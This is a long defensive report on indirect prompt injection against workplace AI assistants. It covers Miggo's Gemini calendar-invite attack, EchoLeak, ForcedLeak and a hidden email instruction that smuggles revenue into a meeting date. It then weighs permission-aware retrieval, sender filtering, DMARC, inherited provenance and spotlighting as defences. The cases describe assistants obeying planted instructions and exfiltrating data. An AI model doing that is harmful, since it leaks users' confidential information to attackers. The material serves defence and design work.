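The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack that used the calendar both to plant instructions and to get data out. The security company Miggo disclosed it in January 2026. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini read the description and followed the instructions. It summarised all the user's meetings for a particular day and created a new event with the summary in its description. It then gave the user a harmless answer.

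The stolen data left through the new event, which Miggo says the attacker could see "in many enterprise calendar configurations". Because the data didn't have to leave through an image or a link, neither the kinds of control that EchoLeak had to get past nor Google's improved detection of suspicious links would have stopped it.

A complete outsider could read the new event only if the company's calendar-sharing settings allowed it. Google notes that people with permission only to check someone's availability can't see event details. Colleagues are more likely than suppliers to have fuller access, so the attack may be more useful to an insider, or to a partner with whom the employee has shared a calendar. In its statement, Miggo doesn't specify which configurations exposed the event.

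SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that the attack no longer works. If Miggo ran its tests after Google expanded its confirmations in 2025, the confirmations evidently didn't stop Gemini from creating the event.

Google's rules for other companies' AI agents may leave a similar gap. From February 2027, agents that connect to Workspace, including Calendar, must use Google interfaces that require the user to confirm sensitive operations. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) gives sending emails, changing who can open a Drive file and making bulk edits as examples. Creating a single event isn't among them, although Google may still treat it as sensitive.

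### Invitations compared with email

An invitation gives an attacker two chances to get text to the assistant, because it goes to both the inbox and the calendar. In *Quarantined, but still on your calendar* (Zorz, 2026), an engineer at Sublime Security, an email security company, explains that a filter may quarantine the email while the meeting still appears on the calendar. A company that relies on its mail filter to stop planted instructions could therefore miss the same instructions in a calendar event.

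Criminals were sending malicious calendar invitations on a large scale by late 2026. Zorz reports that the security company Check Point counted a few thousand malicious invitation emails a month in April, more than 118,000 in September and more than 740,000 in the first two weeks of October. These emails were meant to trick people, not AI assistants, and the figures cover only what Check Point detected. But planted instructions could arrive in the same way, and Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents.

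The victim is probably more likely to notice a malicious event than an old email, because employees look at their calendars every day and a title full of instructions would stand out. Miggo's attack was harder to spot because the instructions were in the description, which people may not read unless they open the event. But it left another trace, an event on the victim's own calendar that contained the stolen summary.

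An event can also remain in the calendar after the email is deleted. Infobae reports a warning from the security company Malwarebytes that deleted events sometimes reappear when devices synchronise, so the user may have to delete them from every calendar application. Zorz advises security teams to make sure removing a malicious email also removes its event.

While the event remains, it can affect any conversation in which the assistant retrieves it, though *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that this isn't guaranteed each time the user asks about the calendar. An event probably becomes less useful to an attacker once its date has passed, because employees ask mostly about upcoming meetings. An email about payment terms could stay relevant for much longer. A weekly event can keep coming up, but reporting it as spam in Google Calendar removes the whole series, according to ConsumerAffairs'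 *Fake Google Calendar entries give phishing scams a new way*.

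## Does permission-aware retrieval close these paths?

Permission-aware retrieval returns only items the person asking may read, so it doesn't keep out text that an outsider sent to that person. The employee in purchasing may read the supplier's email, its shared price list and its invitation to Tuesday's account review, because the supplier sent all three to that employee. All three therefore pass the permission check. The check does limit how far an outsider's text can spread and how much an attack can steal.

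### How permissions get into the index

Each item has an access list naming the users and groups that may open it. Looking up that list in the original system for every possible match would slow down searches. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a paper on company security, makes the general point that access decisions have to be fast and therefore recommends preparing much of the necessary information in advance. Search systems can do this by copying the access lists into the index along with the text.

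Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes how permissions are enforced in a service that developers use to build their own search tools. When the service indexes a SharePoint file, it can copy the file's access list automatically. For sources without this support, the developer has to supply the list. The list usually contains user and group IDs, but Microsoft also provides the special values "all" and "none".

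When an employee asks a question, the application sends Azure AI Search a token that identifies them. The service looks up the employee's groups and adds a filter to the query. An item passes the filter if its access list includes the employee or one of those groups. If the lookup fails, the service returns an error instead of partly filtered results.

Microsoft gives less detail about Copilot's own checks, but Microsoft says they use the same underlying controls as its other workplace services.

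### Why a delivered message passes

Let $I$ be the index, $A(d)$ the access list of item $d$, and $u$ the employee asking question $q$. A system that filters before ranking returns

$$\text{top-}k \text{ by } \text{sim}(q,d), \quad \text{for } d \in I \text{ with } u \in A(d)$$

The rule returns the $k$ best matches among the items the employee may read. When the supplier's email arrives in the employee's mailbox, the employee can read it, so $u \in A(d)$ is true. The rule doesn't depend on who wrote an item, so the email is ranked for the top $k$ like any other.

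A system can also rank first and filter afterwards. It takes the $k$ best matches from the whole index and removes those the employee can't read. If $k$ is 10 and the employee can read only three of the ten, the model receives three chunks unless the system searches again. The supplier's email has to outrank more documents to get into the ten, including some the employee can't read.

Filtering before ranking can therefore help the supplier. Suppose the signed contract is on the legal department's site, which the employee can't open, perhaps for good reason. The filter removes the contract, so the supplier's email ranks higher and the assistant is more likely to repeat its false figure of 10 days. The employee also can't check that figure against the 30 days in the contract.

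### When the copied list is out of date

A copied access list is accurate only as of the last update. Microsoft says Azure AI Search applies SharePoint permissions "as soon as the permissions are synchronized in the index". Until a permission change is synchronized, an employee who has lost access to a file may still get answers from it, and one who has just gained access may not.

Group membership can go out of date separately. Azure AI Search fetches it when the employee asks a question. Amazon's Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base works out a user's groups from data it collected earlier, so someone who left the finance team this morning could still count as a member until the next collection. Developers who write their own permission checks have to handle groups within groups and, as Microsoft notes, change the logic whenever someone's role changes.

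Stale permissions make little difference to the supplier's email, because the recipient could read it all along. They matter more when a company tries to contain a malicious file. If an administrator restricts access to the file but leaves it in place, an assistant that relies on copied permission lists may keep using it in colleagues' answers until the index is updated.

The software can also apply the lists incorrectly. Two preview versions of Azure AI Search from 2025 returned every document when an application used the service's own key and sent no user token. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, so a query without a token no longer returns protected documents. The service also supports only up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file, and Microsoft warns that the service may not enforce any beyond that.

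### Confidentiality and integrity

Read permissions protect confidentiality by keeping information from people who shouldn't see it. The supplier's false payment terms are a problem of integrity, which means keeping information accurate and free from improper influence. The employee is allowed to read the email, and the harm comes from the assistant relying on it.

Two models from the 1970s make the difference exact. Bell-LaPadula ranks people and documents by secrecy, and Biba ranks them by trustworthiness. Their rules are mirror images:

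| | Bell-LaPadula | Biba |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Never from a higher level | Never from a lower level |
| Writing | Never to a lower level | Never to a higher level |

The supplier ranks below the company in secrecy. When the supplier sends an email, it writes to a higher level, which Bell-LaPadula permits because the email reveals none of the company's secrets. Bell-LaPadula also permits the assistant to read the email, which comes from a lower level. The supplier also ranks below the company in trustworthiness, so Biba forbids both the write and the read.

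A company's access lists don't put everything in a strict order like this, but permission-aware retrieval does the same job as Bell-LaPadula's rule on reading. It has no equivalent of Biba's rules. A company couldn't apply Biba's rules strictly, because the assistant would have to ignore all mail from suppliers and the employee would have to look up the suppliers' payment terms by hand.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* similarly concludes that an attacker with few privileges can plant instructions in a document with a low security classification, which many people may read, and that the model may follow them once the system retrieves the document. Checking the user's identity before retrieval doesn't prevent this. In both EchoLeak and the Slack AI case, the victim was allowed to read the attacker's text. Simonovich (2026) reports in *ReLeak* that attackers could still use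 emails to steal data through Copilot more than a year after EchoLeak.

Some newer guidance for companies also focuses on the reader's permissions. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI in companies, defines "identity-aware retrieval" by whether a user, agent or workflow may retrieve and use a piece of knowledge. A company's assistant could be permitted to use the supplier's email and still get the payment terms wrong.

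### One mailbox or 5,000 employees

Permission-aware retrieval greatly reduces the number of people an outsider's text can reach. If a supplier emails false payment terms to one employee at a company of 5,000, the terms can appear only in the assistant's answers to that person. If the same text is in a folder that everyone can read, it can appear in answers to all 5,000 employees.

Suppose that 2% of employees, or 100 people, each ask about the supplier's payment terms once in a given month, and that the system retrieves the false text for half of the questions from people who may read it. These figures are illustrative. In the company-wide folder, the text enters

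$$5{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.5 = 50 \text{ answers}$$

If the supplier's text is in the mailbox of an employee picked at random, it enters an average of $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$ answers, 5,000 times fewer than if it were in the folder. But the supplier would write to the person in purchasing who handles its invoices. If that person is certain to ask, the average rises to 0.5 answers, only 100 times fewer than for the folder.

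One answer may be enough if the person who gets it also approves the payment. The supplier can also send the email to more people, and if the company's all-staff address accepts outside mail, a single message could reach everyone. Every copy would pass the permission check, though a message to all 5,000 employees is more likely to attract attention.

If the employee saves the supplier's email in the company-wide folder, the assistant can retrieve it for 5,000 people instead of one. A company can reduce this risk by limiting who may add files to folders that everyone can read. This restricts write access, so it protects integrity as well.

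### What a successful injection can read

Permissions also limit what an attacker can steal. An assistant that follows an outsider's instructions still searches with the employee's permissions, so it can't retrieve a file the employee couldn't open. RBC-Ukraine's *Помилка Microsoft змусила Copilot довіряти хакерам* describes SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that let attackers reach whatever the victim could access in the organisation.

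Permission-aware retrieval still lets the assistant search every file the employee can open, which can be a great many. Suppose a purchasing employee can open 200,000 files, mostly because colleagues made old project sites available to the whole company. If an administrator reduces this to the 10,000 files the employee needs, the assistant has a twentieth as many files to search when it follows an injected instruction. The reduction matters most if the other 190,000 include salary records or plans for an acquisition.

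John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that many employees can see far more than anyone intended. In the TikTok, a comedy sketch, an employee asks Copilot for help with her goals and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity demonstrated AgentFlayer, told John he had seen many cases of AI agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it. Zenity sells products that monitor such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

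Bargury argues that companies used to get some protection from the effort of searching. An employee might have needed hours to find a badly protected file, but fatigue and frustration don't slow an agent down. An outsider can exploit the agent's speed by planting an instruction. Removing unnecessary access therefore protects the company from both curious employees and injected instructions.

Permission-aware retrieval helps less when the victim needs broad access. A finance director may be authorized to open most of the company's accounts, so an email that takes control of the director's assistant could expose them. It also doesn't help with the 10-day payment terms, because the assistant can cause that harm without reading anything confidential.

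### Checking everyone in the conversation

Ordinary permission checks cover only the person using the assistant. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (September 2025), Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft argue for a stricter rule, under which an assistant should use an item only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it.

Their main example involves an employee, Alice, and an attacker, Bob, who can only email her. Bob suggests a meeting and asks Alice to name a day. His email also contains a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million and suggests meeting on 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd in the draft and sends it, which tells Bob the figure.

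An ordinary permission check would not stop this, because Alice may read the revenue figure. Bhatt and colleagues would check Bob's permissions too. If $P$ is the set of people involved, the condition changes from $u \in A(d)$ to

$$P \subseteq A(d)$$

Here $P$ contains Alice and Bob. Bob can't read the revenue figure, so the assistant must get Alice's explicit consent to use it or, if it sends replies without her review, leave it out. The check also covers anyone Bob copies in and, for a shared document, everyone who can read it.

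This comes close to Bell-LaPadula's rule against writing to a lower level, because it stops the assistant from putting Alice's information where Bob can read it. Bhatt and colleagues say their design "provably protects confidentiality". It doesn't have to detect the hidden instruction, whereas a filter for malicious wording does. But the guarantee depends on accurate access lists, and the researchers acknowledge that lists change and can contain mistakes. When Alice reviews replies, it also depends on her understanding what she agrees to share.

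The paper gives no measurements of the rule in retrieval, such as how often an assistant would have to ask for consent or how many useful documents it would lose. Both numbers could be high for mail from outside, because a supplier can read almost nothing in the company's files. Even a reply confirming a delivery date might need the employee's consent if the date came from an internal schedule. Employees who see such requests all day may start approving them without reading them.

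Microsoft has used a related part of the work in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies train a model further on their own documents. Under the researchers' rule for such models, only people who may read all of the training documents can use the model. Its use there doesn't show that Copilot applies the participant rule when it retrieves documents.

The rule also does not block the false payment terms. The supplier wrote the email and the employee received it, so both are allowed to read it, and the assistant can use it even under the stricter condition.

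EchoLeak is harder to classify because the employee was asking Copilot a question for their own use, not replying to the attacker. Bhatt and colleagues define an active participant as any user involved in the interaction, but they don't discuss a private question that retrieves an outsider's email. A company could count the author of every retrieved item as a participant, but then a single supplier's email among the results would stop the assistant from using any internal document the supplier couldn't read.

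### Newer research on access control

Other researchers are trying to make permission checks more precise. *ARBITER* (2025) uses a language model to enforce role-based access, in which a person's job role determines what they may see. In tests with invented roles, it achieved 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 89%, a measure that combines the share of its positive decisions that were right with the share of positive cases it found. According to the paper, the system isn't ready for use. A 15% error rate would be hard to accept in a control that decides who sees salary records, whereas checking an accurate access list gives the correct answer every time.

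*Permit* (2026) applies permission rules while the model is writing, instead of relying only on filtering documents beforehand or removing sensitive details afterwards. It is meant to work alongside role-based access.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes AC-RAG, which adds fine-grained permission checks, and Retrieval Pivot, which is for systems that follow links between items. Retrieval Pivot checks permissions at every link, so a user can't reach a restricted item through an open one. According to the survey, access and privacy controls commonly make a system slower, less useful or worse at finding relevant text.

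All of this work concerns who may see information. Better permission checks would reduce leaks, but they would still let through a supplier's email that the employee is allowed to read.

### The confidential-mail fault of early 2026

A coding error let Copilot process confidential emails in Sent Items and Drafts but doesn't seem to have affected other folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The affected companies had data-loss-prevention (DLP) policies, which block Copilot from processing items with a chosen label even if the employee is allowed to read them. After Microsoft's fix, Office365ITPros tested such a policy by sending a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents. An administrator could run the same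 test, preferably in several folders.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros, so it had probably begun earlier, although Fox News gives that date as the start. Microsoft issued a service advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

In *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, Shrivastava (2026) reports Microsoft saying that its access controls had stayed in place and that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible, because the fault involved emails that employees had written themselves. Shrivastava also cites a BBC report that a notice about the fault had appeared on an NHS England support site. The NHS said that the emails remained visible only to the people who wrote them and that no patient data had been exposed.

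The policy was sound, but the software didn't apply it to two folders. This enforcement failure doesn't count against the principle of permission-aware retrieval, but it shows that a company can't assume a control works just because an administrator has switched it on.

Even a label-based policy that worked perfectly would probably have let the supplier's email through, because the supplier had no reason to mark the email confidential. Microsoft also mentions DLP policies that keep Copilot from using external emails, and those depend on where a message came from rather than who may read it.

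## Does filtering by sender close these paths?

Sender-based filtering admits, ranks down or excludes items according to who sent or wrote them. It can stop the supplier's email with the false payment terms, even though that email passes every permission check. But strict filtering stops the supplier's accurate emails too. It also tends to miss the false terms once an employee forwards the email or copies its text into a company document.

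### Four policies

A company could exclude all items from outsiders, admit only those from known contacts, rank them below its own items, or admit them with a label showing where they came from.

Exclusion has the most predictable effect. If the assistant never receives the supplier's email, it can't repeat the 10-day terms or follow an instruction in the email. It also can't tell the employee that the supplier has postponed Thursday's delivery.

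Admitting only known contacts keeps out strangers, including the kind of attacker who could have exploited EchoLeak. It doesn't stop the false payment terms, because the supplier is a known contact. The company also has to decide who counts as known. A list that the purchasing team maintains is stricter than a rule that accepts anyone an employee has replied to, since an attacker might need only one reply to get in.

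To rank outsiders' items lower, a search system can multiply the score of each external chunk by a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = w \cdot \text{sim}(q,d)$$

In the earlier example of vector search, the supplier's email scored 0.96 and the contract about 0.97. Multiplying the email's score by a weight of 0.8 lowers it to about 0.77. If the system passes two chunks to the model, the email will still be one of them unless a second internal chunk scores above 0.77. If the email is the company's only document about the supplier, it may still rank first.

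A provenance label does not lower the email's rank, but it records who sent the email and that it came from outside. The assistant might then answer, "According to an email from the supplier, the terms are 10 days", which would give the employee a reason to check the contract. If the model ignores the label and the employee never sees it, the label has no effect unless the system also enforces rules based on labels while the model writes.

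### What Microsoft offers

Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) announces a data-loss-prevention rule that stops Copilot from using emails sent from outside the organisation. The rule has been in public preview since June 2026 and is off until an administrator enables it. In November, Microsoft postponed the start of its general release from January 2027 to June 2027.

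According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule compares the sender's domain with the company's "accepted domains", the ones it has registered for its own mail in Microsoft 365. It doesn't inspect the body of the message. Copilot then leaves external messages out of its answers, summaries and citations, but employees can still open them in Outlook.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) tested the rule with a message from Google about "Google Payments". The message stayed in the inbox, but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also hid mail that had arrived before the administrator turned it on. After an attack, a company could therefore use the rule to remove a batch of malicious emails from Copilot's answers without first identifying each one. Microsoft warns that policy changes can take up to four hours to reach Copilot.

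The test also found that the rule treats mail from a sister company as external if its domain isn't on the accepted list, even when the two companies have linked their separate Microsoft 365 environments.

Office 365 for IT Pros suggests limiting the rule to likely targets, such as executives, with an administrative unit, which groups accounts for management. But according to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot policies don't support administrative units. An administrator can apparently get the same result by selecting people directly. Asböck's set-up guide, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, includes a step for choosing which internal users the policy covers.

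Neither the documentation nor the guide mentions a way to exempt trusted suppliers, so the rule can't serve as a known-contacts policy. Microsoft planned something closer to one. Ferreira (2025), in *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*, reproduces a roadmap entry from April 2025 in which Microsoft promised protection against attacks from "unfamiliar domains" and warnings or labels for external emails. Microsoft scheduled the release for June 2025, but it is unclear whether these controls shipped. The labels would have been for employees, and the entry doesn't mention giving them to the model.

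Two other kinds of control resemble a sender rule but don't filter by sender. Microsoft's *Domain exclusion for web grounding* (2026) describes a list of up to 1,000 domains that an administrator can stop Copilot from using, but the list applies to web pages, not email. An administrator can also hide whole SharePoint sites or, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) explains, block files that have a particular sensitivity label. Neither of these file controls depends on who wrote the file.

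Before the external-email rule existed, administrators needed workarounds. In a Microsoft forum thread, *How to prohibit Copilot from processing the content of all external mails*, a reply suggests automatically giving outside mail a sensitivity label that withholds the rights to view and extract the text. But Copilot works with the employee's own rights, so withholding the right to view would presumably stop the employee from reading the message too.

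### Gaps in the Microsoft rule

The external-email rule doesn't cover a document shared from the supplier's own account, a guest's chat message or a price list that an employee has saved to SharePoint. Microsoft says its rule for labelled items doesn't support calendar invitations, but doesn't say whether the external-email rule does. A company that enables the external-email rule can test this by sending itself an invitation from an outside account and asking Copilot about the meeting.

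It is also unclear whether the rule covers shared mailboxes, such as an accounts or enquiries address, because Microsoft describes it as excluding external emails "received by users". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that Copilot can read any shared mailbox to which the employee has delegated access.

Employees can also bypass the rule by accident. If someone saves the supplier's email as a file and uploads it to Copilot with a question, Microsoft's data-loss-prevention tools don't scan the file's contents. According to Microsoft (2026), the rule does apply to agents that a company builds in Copilot Studio and publishes to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The entry doesn't cover agents published elsewhere.

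### What other vendors offer

It is less clear which of the four policies Google, Slack and independent enterprise search companies offer. Google Calendar's known-sender option resembles the second policy, but it controls what appears on the calendar, not what Gemini may read in the mailbox.

Slack marks messages posted by bots, which is a limited form of provenance label. To exclude messages from guests and partners or rank them lower, a developer would presumably have to look up each poster's account separately.

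A company comparing products should ask each vendor which channels a sender rule covers and how the product identifies the sender. A company that builds its own search system can store the sender with each chunk and apply any of the four policies.

### What SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify

Email doesn't guarantee that a message came from the address in its From field, because the sender's software can put any address there. Three standards help the receiving mail server detect forgeries.

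With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain, such as acme.example, publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on the list. However, SPF applies to the domain in the return address, which mail servers use to report failed deliveries and most readers never see. A message can pass SPF even if its From address shows a different domain.

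DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a digital signature. The sending server signs the body and selected headers with a private key, and the signing domain's owner publishes the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the signed content hasn't changed since someone with the private key signed it. The signing domain can differ from the domain in the From address.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the From address. Let $D_F$ be the domain in the From address, $D_S$ the domain that SPF checked and $D_K$ the domain that signed the message. DMARC passes if

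$$(\text{SPF passes and } D_S \sim D_F) \quad \text{or} \quad (\text{DKIM passes and } D_K \sim D_F)$$

Here $\sim$ means that the two domains belong to the same organisation or, if the owner has chosen strict matching, are identical. The owner also publishes a request for receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Herr and Levine edited the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, which was published on 20 May 2026. According to Suped's *RFC 9989 explained* (2026), the main change is how receivers find a domain's policy. They can now check successive levels of the domain name. This replaces a separately maintained list of public suffixes such as ".co.uk" (*IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification*, 2026).

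A DMARC pass identifies a domain but doesn't show that the text can be trusted. According to IETF's *DMARCbis* (2024), a draft of the new standard, DMARC directly addresses only the forgery of an exact domain, not lookalike domains or misleading display names. An attacker can buy acme-invoices.example, set up SPF and DKIM correctly, and send mail that passes DMARC with the display name "Acme Accounts".

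A message also passes if an attacker sends it from a compromised mailbox at the supplier, because the supplier's own servers send and sign it. The supplier's genuine email with the 10-day terms passes too.

Microsoft doesn't say whether its external-email rule uses the results of these checks. This matters most when a message forges the domain of the company receiving it. If the mail system delivers the message and the rule uses only the sender's address, Copilot will treat it as internal. To reduce this risk, the company can publish a DMARC policy to ask receivers to reject mail that forges its domain, and make sure its own mail system does so.

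### Testing the policies on six items

The table assumes that each policy checks only an item's immediate sender or author and doesn't use email authentication results. In the first row, a stranger has forged the supplier's address.

| Item | Exclude external | Admit known contacts | Rank external lower | Add a provenance label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofed message | Kept out | Gets in | Ranked lower | Wrongly names the supplier |
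| Message from a new but valid domain | Kept out | Kept out | Ranked lower | Correctly names the new domain |
| Message from a compromised supplier | Kept out | Gets in | Ranked lower | Names the supplier, not the attacker |
| Supplier's message forwarded by an employee | Gets in | Gets in | Keeps full rank | Names the employee |
| Supplier's text pasted into an internal document | Gets in | Gets in | Keeps full rank | Names the employee |
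| Assistant's saved summary of the supplier's message | Gets in | Gets in | Keeps full rank | Names the employee or the assistant |

In the first row, the known-contacts policy would keep the forgery out if it also required a DMARC pass, but it would then reject genuine mail from suppliers that haven't set up SPF or DKIM properly. A provenance label should also record the authentication result, because otherwise it makes the forged name more believable.

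The known-contacts policy excludes mail from new domains, whether they belong to attackers or to customers making a first enquiry. The label "acme-invoices.example" is accurate, but an employee could easily read it as the supplier's real domain. Adding that the company had never received mail from that domain would make the warning clearer.

Sender authentication doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over a supplier's account, because the account and the domain are both genuine. A list of trusted suppliers may even make this attack more attractive, since one listed account gives the attacker access to the assistants of every company that trusts it.

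### Why forwarding and copying defeat all four

When an employee forwards the supplier's email in the ordinary way, the mail program creates a new message with the employee's address in the From line and the supplier's text in the body. Microsoft's rule doesn't inspect the body, so Copilot should treat the forwarded copy as internal.

Replies can also carry outside text into internal messages. If the employee answers the supplier, copies in a colleague and leaves the original text below the reply, the employee's Sent Items and the colleague's inbox both contain an internal message with the 10-day terms. Excluding outside senders may therefore fail for many of the emails that employees have answered, which probably include the ones that matter to their work. An administrator could check this by sending an email with a distinctive phrase from an outside account, replying to it from inside and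 asking Copilot about the phrase.

Automatic forwarding can cause the opposite problem, where a known-contacts policy that requires authentication rejects a genuine email from the supplier. Some systems forward the original message with its From address unchanged. SPF then often fails to match because the forwarding server isn't on the supplier's list, though a DKIM signature usually remains valid if nothing has altered the signed content.

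Pasting payment terms from an email into a purchasing guide removes even more information, because the guide usually doesn't record which email they came from. The guide may also seem more authoritative than the email, because the purchasing team maintains it.

A saved summary may be the hardest to recognise as outside text. Suppose the employee asks the assistant for notes on all current suppliers and saves the answer in SharePoint. The notes paraphrase the supplier's email, so searching for its exact wording may not find them.

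### What inherited provenance would change

These last three failures have a common remedy, at least in principle. A new item could keep the origins of everything used to make it. Let $a(d)$ be the author of item $d$, and let $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ be the items it draws on. Its set of origins is then

$$O(d) = \{a(d)\} \cup O(s_1) \cup \cdots \cup O(s_n)$$

The set for the forwarded email would contain both the employee and the supplier. A company that excludes external text could exclude any item whose set includes an outsider, and a company that uses labels could show that the employee forwarded the supplier's words.

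Microsoft says that when Copilot creates content from several files, the new content inherits the highest-priority sensitivity label among them. A summary of one public and one confidential file is therefore confidential. If provenance were inherited in a similar way, the summary would get the status of its least trusted source. Low-integrity text, in the terms of the Biba model, would then no longer gain trust just because an employee had copied it.

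Forwarded mail would be fairly easy to cover, because the mail program can identify the message the employee is forwarding. Saved summaries should be manageable too, because the system can record which chunks it gave the model. It would have to use that record rather than the answer's citations, since in the Slack AI case the attacker's message shaped the answer but wasn't cited.

Pasted text is harder to filter by sender, because the mail program, the clipboard and the word processor would all have to pass on the record of where it came from. Even if they did, an employee who retyped "10 days" would lose that record.

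A second difficulty is that outside origins would spread quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical report draws on ten independent sources and that 20% of all sources come from outside. The chance that a report contains at least some outside material is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

Excluding every such report would keep the assistant from using most of the company's own work. Recording the origin of each chunk would let the assistant leave out the paragraph on the supplier's terms and still use the rest of the report.

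Employees would also need a way to mark text as checked, so that the purchasing guide doesn't stay untrusted after someone confirms the supplier's terms against the contract. Microsoft lets users replace an inherited sensitivity label, and a similar option for provenance would be practical. However, a hurried employee could use it to approve a false figure without looking it up.

Inherited provenance would change nothing in the first three rows of the table. It preserves the recorded origin of a message, so if an attacker wrote the message but the record names the supplier, every copy will name the supplier too.

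### ForcedLeak and the public web form

Some systems accept text from people whose identity nobody has checked. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put an enquiry form on its website and turns each submission into a sales lead in the company's customer database. Salesforce also sells Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents that can read and act on those leads.

According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma Security, which also found GeminiJack, discovered a flaw in this arrangement and reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. It affected organisations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on.

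The attacker filled in the form like any other visitor and put instructions in its Description field. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) notes that this field accepts very long text, which leaves room for instructions among ordinary details. When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the lead, the agent read the description and followed the instructions. It looked up customer data and put it in a web address on a server the attacker controlled.

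Salesforce's list of trusted domains should have prevented the last step, but one domain on it had expired. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the domain was available for $5. Whoever bought it could receive the data at an address Salesforce still trusted. Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce products, reports that Noma considered the expired domain essential to the attack.

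SPF, DKIM and DMARC don't apply to web forms, because a visitor who submits one hasn't sent an email. The form may ask for an email address, but the visitor can type anyone's, including an existing customer's. A filter that accepts text only from known contacts would let the attacker's text through if it relied on this address.

Excluding all external text would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from reading new enquiries. Ranking the text lower would have little effect, because the employee has asked about that particular lead and the agent needs its description to answer. Of the other policies, a provenance label fits this case best, because the database records that the text came through the form even though nobody knows who filled it in. The label "public web form, sender unverified" would always be accurate.

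Salesforce told Salesforce Ben that it had released patches to prevent Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. The patches block the route by which the data left but don't change who can submit text through the form.

### What exclusion gains and what it costs

Microsoft's documentation doesn't report how many attacks the external-email rule stops or how many useful answers employees lose because of it, and neither Office 365 for IT Pros nor Asböck measured these effects. Office 365 for IT Pros guesses that Microsoft is using the long preview partly to find out how well the rule works.

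The disclosed attacks give a rough idea of how much filtering by sender helps. A rule like Microsoft's would have kept out the emails used in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, as long as nobody forwarded or answered them. It wouldn't have stopped GeminiJack's shared document or the message in the Slack AI case, which a member of the workspace wrote. Extending the rule to shared files would have stopped GeminiJack but not the Slack attack.

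How much time employees lose when the assistant excludes external messages depends on their jobs. If someone in purchasing asks the assistant 20 questions a day, six of which need a supplier's email, and finding each email by hand takes three minutes, that person loses 18 minutes a day. An internal auditor who needs outside mail for one question a day loses three minutes. These figures are illustrative, but before turning the rule on, a company could estimate its own by counting how often the assistant's answers cite external messages.

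Besides losing time, users may get outdated answers. If the supplier really has changed its terms from 30 days to 45 and announced this by email, an assistant that can't use the email may repeat the old figure from a purchasing guide. Asböck reports that Copilot notifies users when it has restricted information. This should prompt some of them to check their inbox, but the notice doesn't identify which fact is out of date.

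Excluding outside email is therefore easiest to justify for employees who seldom need it, or whose access would make a successful attack very damaging. It is hardest to justify in purchasing, where employees need suppliers' emails every day, even though a false payment term could do the most harm there.

For those employees, filtering by content is less disruptive. Microsoft's *Prompt injection protection for email* (2026) describes a feature of Defender for Office 365, its mail security service, that scans for planted instructions and quarantines messages it flags with high confidence. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that the feature is on by default for customers with the more expensive Plan 2 licence and acts before a message reaches the mailbox, and recommends the same licence for shared mailboxes that receive outside mail.

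The content filter can catch instructions from a compromised supplier without blocking that supplier's other emails. But it may miss an attack worded like EchoLeak's, and it won't catch the false payment terms. The external-email rule would exclude both messages, along with any correction the supplier sends the next day.

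## What limits the damage when an outsider's text is retrieved anyway?

Employees in purchasing need their suppliers' emails, so an assistant that serves them will sometimes pass an outsider's text to the model. A company can still limit the damage by marking or detecting untrusted text, restricting what the assistant may do after reading it, and closing the routes by which data could leave.

### Marking untrusted text

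Spotlighting alters the untrusted part of the prompt so that the model can tell it apart from the employee's question. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text, and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything between the markers.
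- Datamarking puts a marker between all the words, so "terms are 10 days" becomes "terms^are^10^days".
- Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

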